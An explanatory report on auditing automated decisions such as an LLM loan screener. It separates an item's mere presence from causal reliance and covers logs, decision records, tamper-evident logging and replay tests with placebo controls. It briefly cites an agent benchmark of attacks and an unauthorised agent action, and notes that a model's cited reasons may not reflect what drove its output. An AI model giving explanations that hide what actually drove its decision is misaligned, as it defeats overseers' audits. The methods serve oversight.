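# Causal reliance and the mere presence of information in audits of automated decisions

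## What it means for a decision to rely on a piece of information

An automated decision is one that software makes, or largely prepares, about a person or a case, such as whether to grant a loan, whom to interview, or what to charge for insurance. The software usually has access to far more information than it uses, so an auditor has to distinguish the information the decision relied on from the information that was merely present. Reliance here is causal, meaning roughly that changing the information would have changed the chance of the decision.

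Suppose a lender uses a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, to screen loan applications. The model reads an applicant's file and refuses her. The file contains her income, her payment history and a note, left over from earlier correspondence, about a past medical leave. Did the refusal rely on the note?

The note is the item here, the piece of information whose part in the decision is in question. An auditor who looks into it might come back with any of these claims:

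1. The note was present. The record, database or prompt available at the time contained it.
2. The system accessed the note. A log shows that the system opened it, retrieved it or received it.
3. The model encodes the note. Its internal state, as it processed the file, carried information about the medical leave.
4. The note changed the probability of refusal. This is causal reliance.
5. The note was pivotal. Without it, this applicant would have got her loan, which is the lawyer's but-for test.
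6. Reliance on the note was warranted. The note predicts default well enough to justify the weight that the model gave it.
7. The note was an authorised item. The rules that bind the lender allow it to determine a decision, whether or not it did.

Each claim on this list can be true while the next is false, though it is easy to infer one from the other. The note may be in a scanned attachment while the software that assembles the prompt copies only the income and payment fields. In that case the note was present, but nothing opened it. Or the log may show that the system fetched the attachment, but the prompt builder then cut the text at a length limit just before the note began. The system accessed the attachment, but the model never received the note and so cannot encode it.

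A language model computes an internal state for every piece of text in its prompt, so it will almost inevitably encode something about the note. A researcher might well be able to recover "this applicant took medical leave" from that state, but the output need not depend on it. If the lender deletes the note and the model refuses exactly as often as before, the model encoded the note but did not rely on it.

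Suppose instead that the model refuses this file in 90 runs out of 100 with the note and in 80 out of 100 without it. The decision causally relies on the note, but most of those refusals would have happened anyway, so the note was probably not pivotal for this applicant. Even if it was pivotal, relying on it may be unwarranted if past medical leave doesn't help predict repayment once the lender knows income and payment history. If medical leave does help predict default, the reliance is warranted, but the item is still unauthorised if the lender's rules bar health information.

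A judgement that reliance on a piece of information is warranted or authorised is not evidence that a decision relied on it. For example, lenders may use payment history under any ordinary lending policy, but a particular refusal may not have depended on it at all.

### Setting the item by hand

Some notation makes the causal claims exact. Write D for the decision, x for the item and z for the rest of the case: here D is refusal or approval, x is the note (in the file or deleted), and z is everything else in the file. Then P(D | do(x), z) is the probability of the decision when someone sets the item by hand to the value x and leaves the rest of the case alone. The word "do", which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, marks the setting by hand. The refusal relied causally on the note if

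P(refuse | do(note), z) ≠ P(refuse | do(no note), z).

These are probabilities because a language model usually draws its output partly at random, so the same file can be refused on one run and approved on the next.

Past decisions alone usually can't show whether a model relied on a piece of information. Suppose the lender's archive shows that the model refused 60% of applicants whose files mention medical leave and 35% of the others. People who take long leave often lose income, and the model may have reacted only to the income. The archive gives the probability of refusal among files that happen to have a note about leave, not the probability of refusal when someone adds a note to a file. In principle the auditor could compare files that match on everything except the note, but real archives rarely contain such pairs. Common fairness statistics have the same weakness. *Causal Evidentiary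 Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) points out that measures such as demographic parity (equal rates of favourable decisions across groups) and equalized odds (equal error rates) record associations, so the same gap in error rates could come from an acceptable factor such as education or from discrimination.

The two probabilities alone don't determine how likely it is that the note was pivotal. In the file with 90 refusals in 100 runs with the note and 80 without, suppose the note can only push towards refusal. Then ten of the 90 refusals, or one in nine, would have been approvals without it. If the note pushes some runs towards approval and others towards refusal, the share can be as high as 20 of the 90, since only 20 runs in 100 end in approval without the note. So the chance that the note was pivotal for this applicant is between one in nine and two in nine. More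 reruns with fresh randomness will make the estimates of 90 and 80 more precise, but they won't narrow that range.

Some audits directly claim that a piece of information changed a decision. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a procedure that flags a hiring decision only if the outcome changes when the auditor neutralises the protected proxies, meaning the items that carry information about a protected trait. This takes two queries to the scoring system per decision. It works when the scorer always gives the same application the same score, but if the scorer samples its answers, a single pair of runs could differ by chance. The procedure also misses any proxy that nobody listed, a limitation noted in the paper, so the absence of a flag is much weaker evidence than a flag.

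An item can also fail to be pivotal because something else in the file would have produced the refusal alone (overdetermination). *AUDITA* (2026), a paper on tracing harm through systems of several AI agents, takes two concepts of causation from philosophy, dependence and production, which give different answers in such cases. Conversely, an item can be pivotal even when the decision does not causally rely on it. Suppose the model refuses a borderline file half the time with or without the note, but any edit, even deleting a comma, changes the random draw. Deleting the note may then flip this applicant's result while the probability of refusal stays at one half, and it would be odd to call that reliance on medical information.

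When a system works in steps, an auditor must decide whether holding "the rest of the case" fixed includes the system's later steps. Suppose the screener reads the note, orders an additional credit check because of it, and refuses because of the result. If the auditor deletes the note and lets the later steps run normally, the difference in outcome is the note's total effect. If the auditor deletes the note but forces the later steps to come out as they did originally, any remaining difference is the note's direct effect. Causal reliance is a total effect, because z covers the file but not the system's later steps. An auditor who held the credit check fixed would measure only the note's small effect on the last step, and would be misled about its effect on the refusal.

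*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) illustrates the difference between total and direct effects with an invented agent. A retrieval step returns 0 or 1. A later tool call copies that value nine times in ten and inverts it otherwise, and the outcome is the average of the two values. In a run where both values are 1, the outcome is 1. If the retrieval is redrawn at random and the tool call copies the new value, the expected outcome falls to 0.5, a total effect of −0.5. If the tool call is instead held at 1, the expected outcome falls only to 0.75, a direct effect of −0.25.

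In one run in ten, the tool call inverts. If the auditor holds the randomness of such a run fixed, the two paths cancel. The outcome is 0.5 whatever the retrieval returns, so the total effect is exactly zero, although the direct effect is still 0.25 in size. Mahale concludes that an exact zero does not certify that a step did nothing. However, the zero applies only to that run. Over many fresh runs of the same chain, the average outcome is 0.95 when the retrieval is set to 1 and 0.05 when it is set to 0. This constructed example does not provide a failure rate for real systems, but it shows why auditors who report "no effect" have to state what they held fixed, including the randomness.

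### Having a reason and acting on it

Philosophers have studied an older version of this problem, in which a person has a good reason to do something and does it, but for a different reason. *Reasons for Action* (2016), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it, meaning one that counts in its favour. A corrupt Chancellor might have the obesity figures but act for a different motivating reason, introducing the tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company.

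Donald Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" builds an argument on the gap between having a reason and acting on it. Consider a man who has two reasons to vacuum early in the morning. He believes that he will have no time later, and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. He is aware of both reasons, but he may have acted on only one. Neither the content of the reasons nor how well they fit the action settles which. Davidson answered that the man acted on the reason that caused his action.

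Philosophers dispute how much follows from this. Alvarez (2013), in *Explaining Actions and Explaining Bodily Movements*, separates a strong conclusion from a weak one. The strong conclusion is that a reason is a mental state, a belief together with a desire, that causes the body to move. Some philosophers accept Davidson's argument but draw only the weak conclusion, that the "because" in "he did it because he would have no time later" is causal, for instance in that it supports claims about what would have happened otherwise. An audit needs only the weak conclusion, since auditors do not have to decide whether a language model has beliefs or desires to find out whether it refuses less often when the note is removed.

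The corresponding question for beliefs concerns the epistemic basing relation, which connects a belief to the reason for which a person holds it. A person can have excellent evidence for something and still believe it out of wishful thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* sorts the main accounts into causal, counterfactual and belief-based ones (along with mixtures). Each has a well-known counterexample with a close parallel in the loan case.

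On a causal account, a belief rests on a reason if the reason causes the belief in an appropriate way, but it is difficult to say which ways are appropriate. In Alvin Plantinga's example, a man suddenly sees Sylvia, becomes rattled, drops his tea and scalds his leg. His belief that he sees Sylvia helps cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it is not his reason for believing that his leg hurts. Now suppose that the note on medical leave is forty pages of clinical letters, which push the payment history past the length of text that the model can take in, and that the model refuses because the payment history is missing. Deleting the note would change the probability of refusal, so the decision causally relied on the note. But it would be false to say that the model penalised medical leave, and an auditor could show this by replacing the letters with forty pages of harmless text.

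Kevin McCain's repair is to count only direct causes, which excludes Sylvia because the pain comes between her and the belief. But basing then no longer passes along a chain of inference. If Sally infers a second belief from a first, and a third from the second, her third belief is not based on the first. Auditors should hesitate to accept this consequence. If one model summarises the file and another decides on the summary, a lender could argue on McCain's account that the decision never rested on the note, however much the note had influenced the summary.

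Counterfactual accounts grew out of a different problem. In an example from Keith Lehrer, a superstitious lawyer believes his client is innocent of a murder because of a card reading. He then finds a complicated line of reasoning that shows the client is innocent, but it affects his emotions too little to produce the belief by itself. Lehrer thought the lawyer could still know, through the reasoning, that his client was innocent. Alvin Goldman thought the belief was not knowledge if it depended on the cards alone. Marshall Swain sided with Lehrer and proposed that a belief is based on a reason if the reason caused it or would have caused it had the actual causes been missing.

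Joseph Tolliver's counterexample to Swain is a physics student who measures the length of a pendulum and calculates its period. Her belief about the period is based on her belief about the length. But since each can be calculated from the other, Tolliver argues, her belief about the period would have caused her belief about the length if the measurement had not, and so Swain's account wrongly implies that her belief about the length is based on her belief about the period. An auditor could make the same mistake with the loan file. Perhaps the payment history caused the refusal, but the model would have refused because of the note if the payment history had been clean. That would be a worrying fact about the screener, but it would still be wrong to report the note as the basis of this refusal.

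Belief-based accounts, which philosophers call doxastic, hold that a belief rests on a reason if the person takes the reason to be good evidence for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of Ezekiel, who believes whatever his cult leader tells him. The leader tells him that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. Ezekiel accepts this, but his other beliefs do not thereby come to rest on his belief in God. Young children pose the opposite problem, because they seem to believe things for reasons well before they have any concept of evidence. A lender could create a case like Ezekiel's by adding a line to its model's instructions stating that all refusals rest on payment history. The model might repeat that line when asked, but the line would not change what its refusals rest on.

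Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, also lists a dispositional account, on which, roughly, a belief rests on a reason if the person is disposed to revise or give up the belief on losing that reason. This is the closest of the accounts to what an auditor can test, by removing the item of information and seeing whether the decision changes. It fails as a definition because someone with two sufficient reasons can lose either one and keep the belief. As a first test for the loan file, however, it is much better than asking the model to explain its decision.

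### The person who reads the output

So far the model has made the decision alone, but in many institutions it only advises. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) gives the example of a credit score that, in theory, assists a sales manager who decides whether to grant credit. Such a decision seems to fall outside the EU's rule on decisions "based solely on automated processing". The United Kingdom's version of the test, as *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) reports it, is whether there was "no meaningful human involvement". An auditor therefore has to consider both whether the model relied on the note and whether the loan officer relied on the model.

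The same notation applies to the officer, where D is her final decision, x is the model's recommendation and z is the rest of what she had in front of her. Suppose that the note raises the model's probability of recommending refusal from 0.4 to 0.7, and that on this file the officer refuses 90% of the time when the model recommends refusal and 20% of the time when it recommends approval. If she never sees the note herself, its effect on the final decision is the product of the two differences, 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the applicant's chance of refusal rises from 48% to 69%. If the officer ignored the recommendation, the note would have no effect on her decision, even though the model would still rely on it just as much.

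Often she does see the note, and then it can influence the refusal without going through the model. A test of the model could find no reliance on the note even though the officer refused because of what she read. Her agreement with the model, even in 95 cases out of 100, doesn't settle much either, because her signature doesn't show whether she followed the recommendation each time or read each file and came to the same view.

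## What logs and decision records can show

The loan officer's signature is one entry in a longer record. The screener may be an agent, meaning a language model that works in steps and can call tools such as a database search. In that case, the software that runs it can log the applicant's file as it stood at the time, the documents each search returned, every tool call with its arguments and result, the text sent to the model, the model's output, and the model version.

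*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tracer that collects such a record while a coding agent works. It copies the session transcript unchanged, indexes it into messages, tool calls and results, and flags missing or unfamiliar rows so that reviewers can see the gaps. A second agent then groups the entries and draws links between them, such as "supports". Kim and colleagues warn that these links are an interpretation, though the entries do not depend on them.

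An auditor can tell from the log entries alone that a search returned the note, that the prompt contained its text, and that a particular model version received the prompt and answered "refuse". These entries establish that the note was present and that access to it was recorded, but not whether it affected the answer.

### Recorded, inferred and declared links

The standard vocabulary for such links is PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013. It distinguishes entities (a document, a score), activities (a search, a model call) and the agents involved, and it has relations for an activity using or generating an entity. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, adapts PROV to language-model agents, using nine relations. For each relation, it lists the possible origins, which are the ways someone could know that the relation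 holds. A link is recorded (the survey's term is "instrumented") if the running software emits it, inferred if a person or a model assigns it afterwards, and declared if the agent asserts it.

| Relation | Example from the loan case | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The software supplied the note to the screening step | Recorded |
| Generate | The screening step produced the refusal | Recorded |
| Update | A new address replaced the old one in the same field | Recorded if the store keeps versions, otherwise inferred |
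| Trigger | The note caused the system to order a credit check at all | Recorded if a fixed rule orders the check, inferred if the model chose to |
| Depend-on | Without the note, the step would have behaved differently | Inferred |
| Derive | A summary of the file restates the note | Inferred or declared |
| Support | The note's content is good grounds for a claim | Inferred or declared |
| Contradict | The note and a tool result cannot both be true | Inferred or declared |
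| Invalidate | A later, more authoritative letter makes the note unusable as grounds | Inferred or declared |

Auditors most easily read too much into the "use" relation. As Wang and colleagues put it, a step may consume ten artifacts and depend on one. "Depend-on" is roughly causal reliance at the level of a single step, and it doesn't always extend to the final decision. In Mahale's invented agent, when the tool call inverts, the tool call depends on the retrieval and the outcome depends on the tool call, yet the outcome is the same whatever the retrieval returns. "Support" concerns only whether one content justifies another, so a false entry in an agent's memory can drive an action without justifying anything.

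Even a log of every token can't reveal dependence, because it describes only the run that took place. Depend-on compares that run with a hypothetical one in which the step never had the note. Wang and colleagues therefore advise builders of auditable agents to keep logging at the level of steps, and to put resources into the means to rerun a step with changed input and a protocol for human judgements of support.

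Steps that follow an explicit rule are an exception. If the lender's code orders a credit check whenever a file contains the word "medical", an auditor can read from the rule what would happen with and without the note, so the log and the code together show that the note triggered the check. A language model's weights are also a complete rule in a sense, but the straightforward way to find the model's output without the note is to run it, which is a replay.

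A citation shows only that the agent declared a link to a source. Wang and colleagues point out that the cited passage may have played no part in the answer, and that an entry in the agent's memory may have caused an action without appearing in the agent's account. They also treat a reasoning trace as text the model produced, not as an observation of the computation behind the output.

### Reconstructing a run from its log

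In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models that read logs for an investigator report only what the logs support. They used saved runs from a simulated bank in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents under attack. The agents had been told to write a short account of their action before every tool call and to list the labels of the inputs they were acting on. The researchers selected 64 actions, each with one value to trace, such as an account number. They asked GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether the value occurred in the user's request, which earlier records contained it, and which of those records the agent had cited. The researchers derived the reference answers mechanically from the full record, using exact text matching and table lookup.

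In one case the agent read a bill and paid the account number on it, citing "in-3". The bill is a possible source because it contains the number, but only a table linking "in-3" to a stored record can establish that the agent cited the bill. Without this table, the evidence didn't settle the question in 28 of the 64 cases. Sonnet located the value correctly in all 64 cases, but it made an unsupported claim about the citation in 26 of those 28. Luna did so in 21. With the table, Sonnet gave a definite and supported answer in 24 of the 28 cases and Luna in 21. A simple program that did the matching and lookups made no errors with or without the table.

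Of Sonnet's 26 unsupported answers, 22 agreed with the full record. An evaluation that scored only correctness would have credited those 22, although an investigator could not have defended them from the evidence supplied. Asking a second reader is a weak safeguard, since in 11 cases both models gave the same correct but unsupported answer. The study covers 13 tasks in one simulated environment, and the researchers themselves removed the tables, so 26 in 28 is not an error rate for real investigations. Even a fully supported finding here establishes only what the agent declared, and Yun and colleagues state explicitly that a saved citation does not establish internal causal reliance.

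Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, go beyond where information came from and label how a step used it. Their aim is to find the decisive error in failed runs of systems of several agents. In their example, a program correctly finds that Braintree and Honolulu are the farthest-apart birthplaces of US presidents, a later agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the final answer repeats the mistake. For each event in a run, a model called Jev estimates which earlier event it mainly relies on. For up to two likely sources per event, Jev then picks one of nine labels:

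- faithful use
- unverified adoption (treating a guess as established fact)
- inapplicable use (information about the wrong entity, period or unit, for instance)
- misinterpretation
- propagation of an existing error
- correction
- correction that adds a new error
- unrelated (the event did not actually use the source)
- unknown

Finally, Jev rereads the whole run, along with the links and the labels for errors or repairs, and identifies the decisive step.

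Guo and colleagues validated the labels only indirectly, by testing whether the method that uses them could find the step annotated as decisive in a failed run. On 1,228 failed runs from five test sets, the method named that step 57.6% of the time on average, against 52.0% for Jev reading the runs without links or labels. On the four sets where they tested the method's components separately, adding the labels to the dependency links raised accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points, and shuffling links and labels between pairs of events lowered it. In one set with injected errors, 70% of the audited links into the decisive step carried a label for a newly introduced error, against 4% of the links into earlier steps. The signal was weaker for naturally occurring failures, where 11.9% of decisions with such a label were decisive, against 5.2% of decisions without a label.

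They did not compare the labels with human judgements, or remove a source and rerun the step. The accuracy figures also can't show whether Jev distinguishes "faithful use" from "unrelated", because the final diagnosis receives no label for links that Jev judged to be either. An audit of reliance needs this distinction to separate information that a step used from information that was merely present. The labels are probably best used to choose which links to test by replay.

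### What makes a decision record sufficient

Logs keep the material and the outcome, and often lose the reasoning that connected them. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, asks what a separate record of the decision would have to contain. Such a record is sufficient if it is true and if a reader who has only the record and the items it cites can explain the decision, tell how far to rely on it, re-derive it (or see why nobody can) and challenge it. Brandes argues that the record must answer ten questions, because leaving any one of them open defeats at least one of those uses. Put to the loan refusal, they are roughly these:

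1. What did someone assert about the application, and who asserted it?
2. Why was the matter not already settled?
3. On what material did the lender decide?
4. Who or what decided?
5. Which rule applied, and how?
6. What status resulted, and where and for how long does it hold?
7. What does the refusal not establish?
8. What must stay true for it to hold?
9. Can anyone re-derive the decision, and which parts can nobody repeat?
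10. Where and on what grounds can the applicant challenge it?

Software can check whether a record has the required form, which Brandes calls conformance. A reader must judge whether the answers are specific enough to use (adequacy), and checking whether they are true (fidelity) requires evidence from outside the record. These checks don't show whether the decision was right, but a sufficient record of a wrong decision lets a reviewer find the error.

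Checking a record against a schema can be a very weak test. Brandes seeded 164 defects, one at a time, into three invented records. Validation against an existing schema caught the 51 defects in which a required section was missing and none of the other 113. Brandes chose the defects, so these numbers don't measure the detection rate for real records. But the schema also accepted a record whose claim, rule, scope, limits and challenge route were all empty.

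Decision records are weak evidence of causal reliance because they may not accurately report what influenced a decision. Suppose the lender's record lists only income and payment history as the material. If the model also received the note, the prompt log will show that the record omitted it. If the record does list the note, it still cannot show whether the note affected the decision.

Reasons written down when a decision is made are more useful than reasons written later. Brandes takes this from administrative law. The US Supreme Court restated in 2020 that courts review an agency's action on the grounds it invoked when it acted, and that the agency may later elaborate on those grounds but not supply new ones. A later account may be accurate, but a reader can't distinguish it from a rationalisation. If the lender asks its model for reasons only after the applicant complains, the model produces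 a new text with the refusal already in its input. Reasons written at the time at least record what the lender claimed before it knew what the dispute would be about. They are still declared links, though, and recording them early doesn't make them evidence of dependence.

Timestamps can also be altered, so tamper protection helps. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels. At the lowest, anyone with access can change an entry undetected. An append-only log prevents deletion and reordering. A hash-chained log ties each entry to the earlier ones with a cryptographic fingerprint, so altering one breaks the links after it. Digital signatures, the highest level, let an outsider verify the entries without relying on the original system. In the paper's tests, checking actions before execution and writing tamper-evident records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds,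 so speed is a weak reason to leave protection out.

Protection of this kind can show that nobody rewrote the lender's log after the complaint, but not that the log was complete or truthful to begin with. Brandes cites a proof by Zhao and colleagues that a record written only by the audited party cannot establish that nothing was left out. Wang and colleagues add that a protected trace can still contain a wrongly inferred link.

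### When absence from a log rules out reliance

A log can sometimes show that a decision did not rely on a piece of information. If the note reached the lender a day after the refusal, the refusal did not rely on it. A step can depend on a document only if it received the document or something the document influenced. So if a complete log shows that neither the note nor anything it influenced reached any step, the decision did not rely on the note. But it is hard to establish that a log records everything each step received.

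A missing log entry may mean that an event didn't happen or that nobody logged it. Nian and colleagues suggest that telling these cases apart may require explicit markers for the start and end of each phase, and they treat this as an open problem. An entry showing that a memory search began, returned nothing and ended is evidence that nothing was retrieved, which an auditor can't infer from a log with no entry for memory searches.

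The log must also cover the steps before the model runs. Say a search returns five documents, including the note, and a privacy filter removes the note before the prompt is built. The model never receives the note, but the note may have pushed the payment history out of the top five results, and the model may have refused because the payment history was missing. In that case, an auditor who read only the prompts would wrongly conclude that the note had no effect. An auditor could also miss the note if a summary from last year paraphrased it, because a text search for the original wording wouldn't find the paraphrase.

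Even a log without these gaps records only the information that entered during the run. The model may have learned about the medical leave in training, perhaps because the applicant is a local politician whose illness was in the newspapers, or because the lender trained the model further on old correspondence. A proxy, such as a year's gap in her employment history, can have the same effect. In either case the auditor may correctly conclude that the refusal did not rely on the note, but her medical leave may still have played a part.

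### What a later replay needs

Since the log can't establish dependence, its most useful contribution may be to make a later replay possible. For that, the lender has to store more than a reader of the log would need:

- The exact text that the model received, together with the code and settings that assembled it. A list of document names won't reveal that a length limit cut the note.
- The contents of documents, memory entries and tool results as they stood at the time. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that shows a database call but omits the query and the returned data, which leaves the auditor unable to reconstruct it.
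- The model version that actually answered, the sampling settings and any random seed, along with continued access to that version.
- The order of the steps, and the table that links the agent's own labels to stored records.
- A working copy or simulation of the tools. Stored results cover only the calls that the system made, and without the note it might order a different credit check.

These requirements conflict with privacy. If a lender deletes the medical note to protect the applicant, an auditor can no longer test whether the note counted against her.

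Complete storage also does not guarantee that a rerun will reproduce the original decision. Yun and colleagues set the sampling temperature to zero and fixed the seed where they could, but caution that this does not make a hosted model deterministic. In earlier work on the same set of runs, they tried removing a suspected source and rerunning the agent, but only one case qualified. In that case, the unauthorised action did not recur in two reruns without the source or in two unchanged reruns, so the experiment could not show whether the source had mattered.

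## Changing the information and rerunning the decision

A replay runs the same system again on the same case, with or without an edit to one piece of information. If the lender has stored what a replay needs, an auditor can run the screener a few hundred times on the applicant's file with the medical note and a few hundred times on an edited file, then compare how often each version ends in refusal. The procedure has six steps:

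1. Restore the file as it stood, along with the model version, instructions and settings that produced the refusal. Let later steps, such as an additional credit check, run normally.
2. Choose the edit to the note.
3. Write some placebo edits, which are changes that should not matter, such as rewording an equally long letter about a change of branch. They measure how far the decision moves when anything at all changes.
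4. Write a positive control, which is a change that ought to matter, such as adding a recent default to a file that the model often approves. If even this leaves the refusal rate where it was, the test probably can't detect reliance on anything.
5. Run every version many times, in mixed order, so that a change on the provider's servers affects all versions alike.
6. Compare the refusal rates and state the margin of error.

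The auditor should choose the edits and the number of runs before seeing any results. Someone who tests twenty items at the usual 5% threshold will find, on average, one that seems to matter even if none does. Running the unedited file also checks step 1. If the restored system approves the applicant in 198 replays out of 200, something about the system or the file has probably changed since the refusal.

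### Keeping the system the same

Step 1 is difficult when the lender rents its model from a provider. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Advanced usage* describes two aids. Setting a seed, the number that starts the random number generator, makes outputs "(mostly) deterministic". A fingerprint helps users notice when OpenAI has changed its servers' configuration. OpenAI says elsewhere that such changes may happen a few times a year, and that answers can occasionally differ even when the seed, settings and fingerprint all match. Microsoft offers the same controls and calls some variation in that situation "not uncommon".

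Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most probable next word, does not remove the variation either. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces it to the way servers process requests in batches. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, and it slightly alters the arithmetic. The lender can avoid this if it runs the model on its own machines, but the model will run more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a deterministic mode in SGLang, a program for running language models.

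Auditors need placebo edits because rewording a prompt can change the output more than repeating it does. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that exact repeats at temperature zero gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. With perturbed inputs, the shares rose to 57% and 27%. These figures count differences in text, so many of the differing answers may have meant the same thing. Still, an auditor who compared the edited file only with exact repeats could mistake a shift that any edit would have caused for an effect of the note.

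Borderline applicants are the hardest to test because a single replay is especially unreliable for their files. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much the probability of each word varies between identical runs, and found the variation negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) examined how consistently Llama 3.1 8B declines harmful requests. One run agreed with the result of five runs 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature one. These figures somewhat overstate the reliability of a single run, because it was one of the five. If the screener refuses a file 74% of the time, a single replay of the unedited file will end in approval about one time in four.

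### Deletion, neutral replacement and reversal

An auditor can edit the note in at least three ways, and each answers a different question.

| Edit | Example | Question | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Remove the note | Would the refusal rate differ if the file had no such note? | The gap may itself affect the model |
| Neutral replacement | Put a note of equal length about a new telephone number in its place | Does the note's content matter, beyond there being a note? | No text is perfectly neutral |
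| Reversal | Replace it with a note that the applicant has never taken medical leave | Does it matter which way the content points? | It removes bad news and adds good news at once |

Deletion is the simplest edit, but it can create an unnatural input. The file might list an attachment that it doesn't contain, or a later letter might refer to a note that isn't there. The screener would rarely see such a file in ordinary use, and the model might refuse because the file looks incomplete.

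Brilli and Georgila (2026), in *Identity or Evidence?*, show how deleting information can mislead an audit. They gave Claude Opus 5 the names of 286 gene-disease pairs, each with a dossier of genetic evidence, and asked whether a drug programme that had completed Phase II trials would advance further. The model was right 78.3% of the time with the dossier and 83.6% without it. Deleting the dossier also shortened the prompt, changed its format and removed the place where evidence would go, so the difference alone cannot show that the model relied on the dossier's content and was misled by it. Accuracy was also lower than with no dossier when the researchers substituted another pair's dossier or scrambled the numbers, so the mere presence of a block of figures may have lowered accuracy.

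The placebo dossiers don't show that the model ignored the content, either. The genuine dossiers had little predictive value, so replacing them removed little signal. Brilli and Georgila conclude that deletion alone cannot establish use of content, and they recommend placebos that replace real signal. They also ran a positive control, adding a single line that agreed with the correct answer 95% of the time. Accuracy rose to 96.2% with this line and fell to 47.9% when the line was uninformative, because the model followed it almost every time in both versions. The test could therefore detect reliance on a direct statement of the answer, but it might not detect reliance on evidence spread across a dossier.

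The model may have done well without the dossier because it already knew the outcomes. When the researchers asked it to recall each recorded outcome, it gave a substantive answer for 238 pairs and was right on 83.6% of them. Those answers agreed with its earlier predictions 93.7% of the time. It also knew roughly how many drug programmes the database listed for each pair, which biological reasoning would not supply. When deleting an item doesn't change the decision, the model may have had the same information from training, or something else in the file may have been enough to produce the same decision.

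An auditor can learn more by removing information gradually than by deleting it all at once. On 96 questions about scientific papers, Brilli and Georgila masked a growing share of the words in the supporting passage. Accuracy was 99.0% with the full passage, 95.8% with a third of the words masked, 86.5% with two thirds masked and 53.1% with all of them masked. A missing section of the prompt would not easily explain such a steady decline, although masked text is itself unnatural. An auditor could similarly remove details from the medical note one at a time, but should track refusals rather than accuracy, because accuracy can stay the same while many individual decisions change.

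### A five-document reversal test

Reversal usually gives the strongest contrast, so it is useful for screening many systems with little testing. Usman (2026), in *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context*, tested whether a contrast between two sets of five documents predicts how an agent will respond to much larger sets. The agents made six decisions about workplace policy, each with an office-centred option (scored 0), a hybrid option (1) and a remote-centred option (2). An agent read five posts in favour of either office work or remote work, and the two sets were matched for strength and tone. The audit effect is the average score after the office posts minus the average score after the remote posts, so it is negative when decisions moved with the evidence. Usman then measured the same contrast with 45 different posts, using 20 pairs of runs for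 each comparison.

The main test used three models whose results had played no part in the design, which made 18 combinations of model and decision. The five-document and 45-document effects had a rank correlation of 0.855, where 1 would mean that both put the combinations in the same order. Usman had decided in advance to flag any combination with a five-document effect of at least 0.20 in either direction. All nine flagged combinations also had an effect of at least 0.20 with 45 documents, but so did four of the nine unflagged ones. The direction of the effect changed in one flagged combination. On office investment, the model LFM2.5 moved slightly against the evidence when given five documents (+0.20), but moved with the evidence when given 45 (−0.30). A flag is a good reason to run the full test, but a system that isn't flagged may still have a large effect.

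An audit's result can depend on which edit the auditor chooses, as one of Usman's preliminary experiments shows. Llama 3.2-3B read 50 posts and chose a policy, in 50 runs per version. It chose remote-first every time with both a mostly remote-friendly set and a balanced set, but with mostly office-friendly posts it chose hybrid in 34 of 50 runs. An auditor who started from the remote-friendly set would find no reliance after replacing it with the balanced set, but a large effect after replacing it with the office-friendly set. Neutral replacement and deletion can also give different results. Across seven other models, a balanced dossier moved the average decision by 0.12 to 0.48 points compared with no documents.

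The posts were synthetic and covered a single topic, and nobody tested with human readers whether the opposing sets were equally persuasive. When the 45 posts were presented as a static dossier instead of a scrolling feed, the short test's predictions narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.071). Usman also tested three GPT-5.6 agents in OpenAI's Codex. The short test ranked their 45-document effects well, but those effects were small, and none was significant after correction for multiple tests. The method measures the effect of a whole set of documents, so an auditor interested in the effect of one note still has to edit that note.

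### A worked replay

Suppose the auditor of the loan refusal runs three versions of the file 200 times each, with these invented results:

| Version | Refusals in 200 replays | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medical note | 148 | 74% |
| Medical note, with a placebo edit elsewhere | 146 | 73% |
| Neutral note in its place | 104 | 52% |

The estimated effect of the note's content is 74 − 52 = 22 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is

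1.96 × √(0.74 × 0.26/200 + 0.52 × 0.48/200) ≈ 0.09,

so the interval runs from about 13 to 31 points. The placebo edit moved the rate by one point, with a margin of about nine, so editing in itself is an unlikely explanation for the 22. If the placebo version had produced 110 refusals instead, the auditor would have had almost no evidence that the medical content mattered.

These results support a finding of causal reliance for this file and this system. But they come from only one neutral note, and another might have given a refusal rate of 45% or 60%. Rerunning the same note would not show how much the rate depends on its wording, so the auditor should divide the replays among several neutral notes and several placebo edits. Varying the wording matters even more at temperature zero, where most replays of one wording will agree.

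The number of replays depends on the smallest effect that the auditor wants to detect. For a difference d between refusal rates p₁ and p₀, the number needed for each version is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / d².

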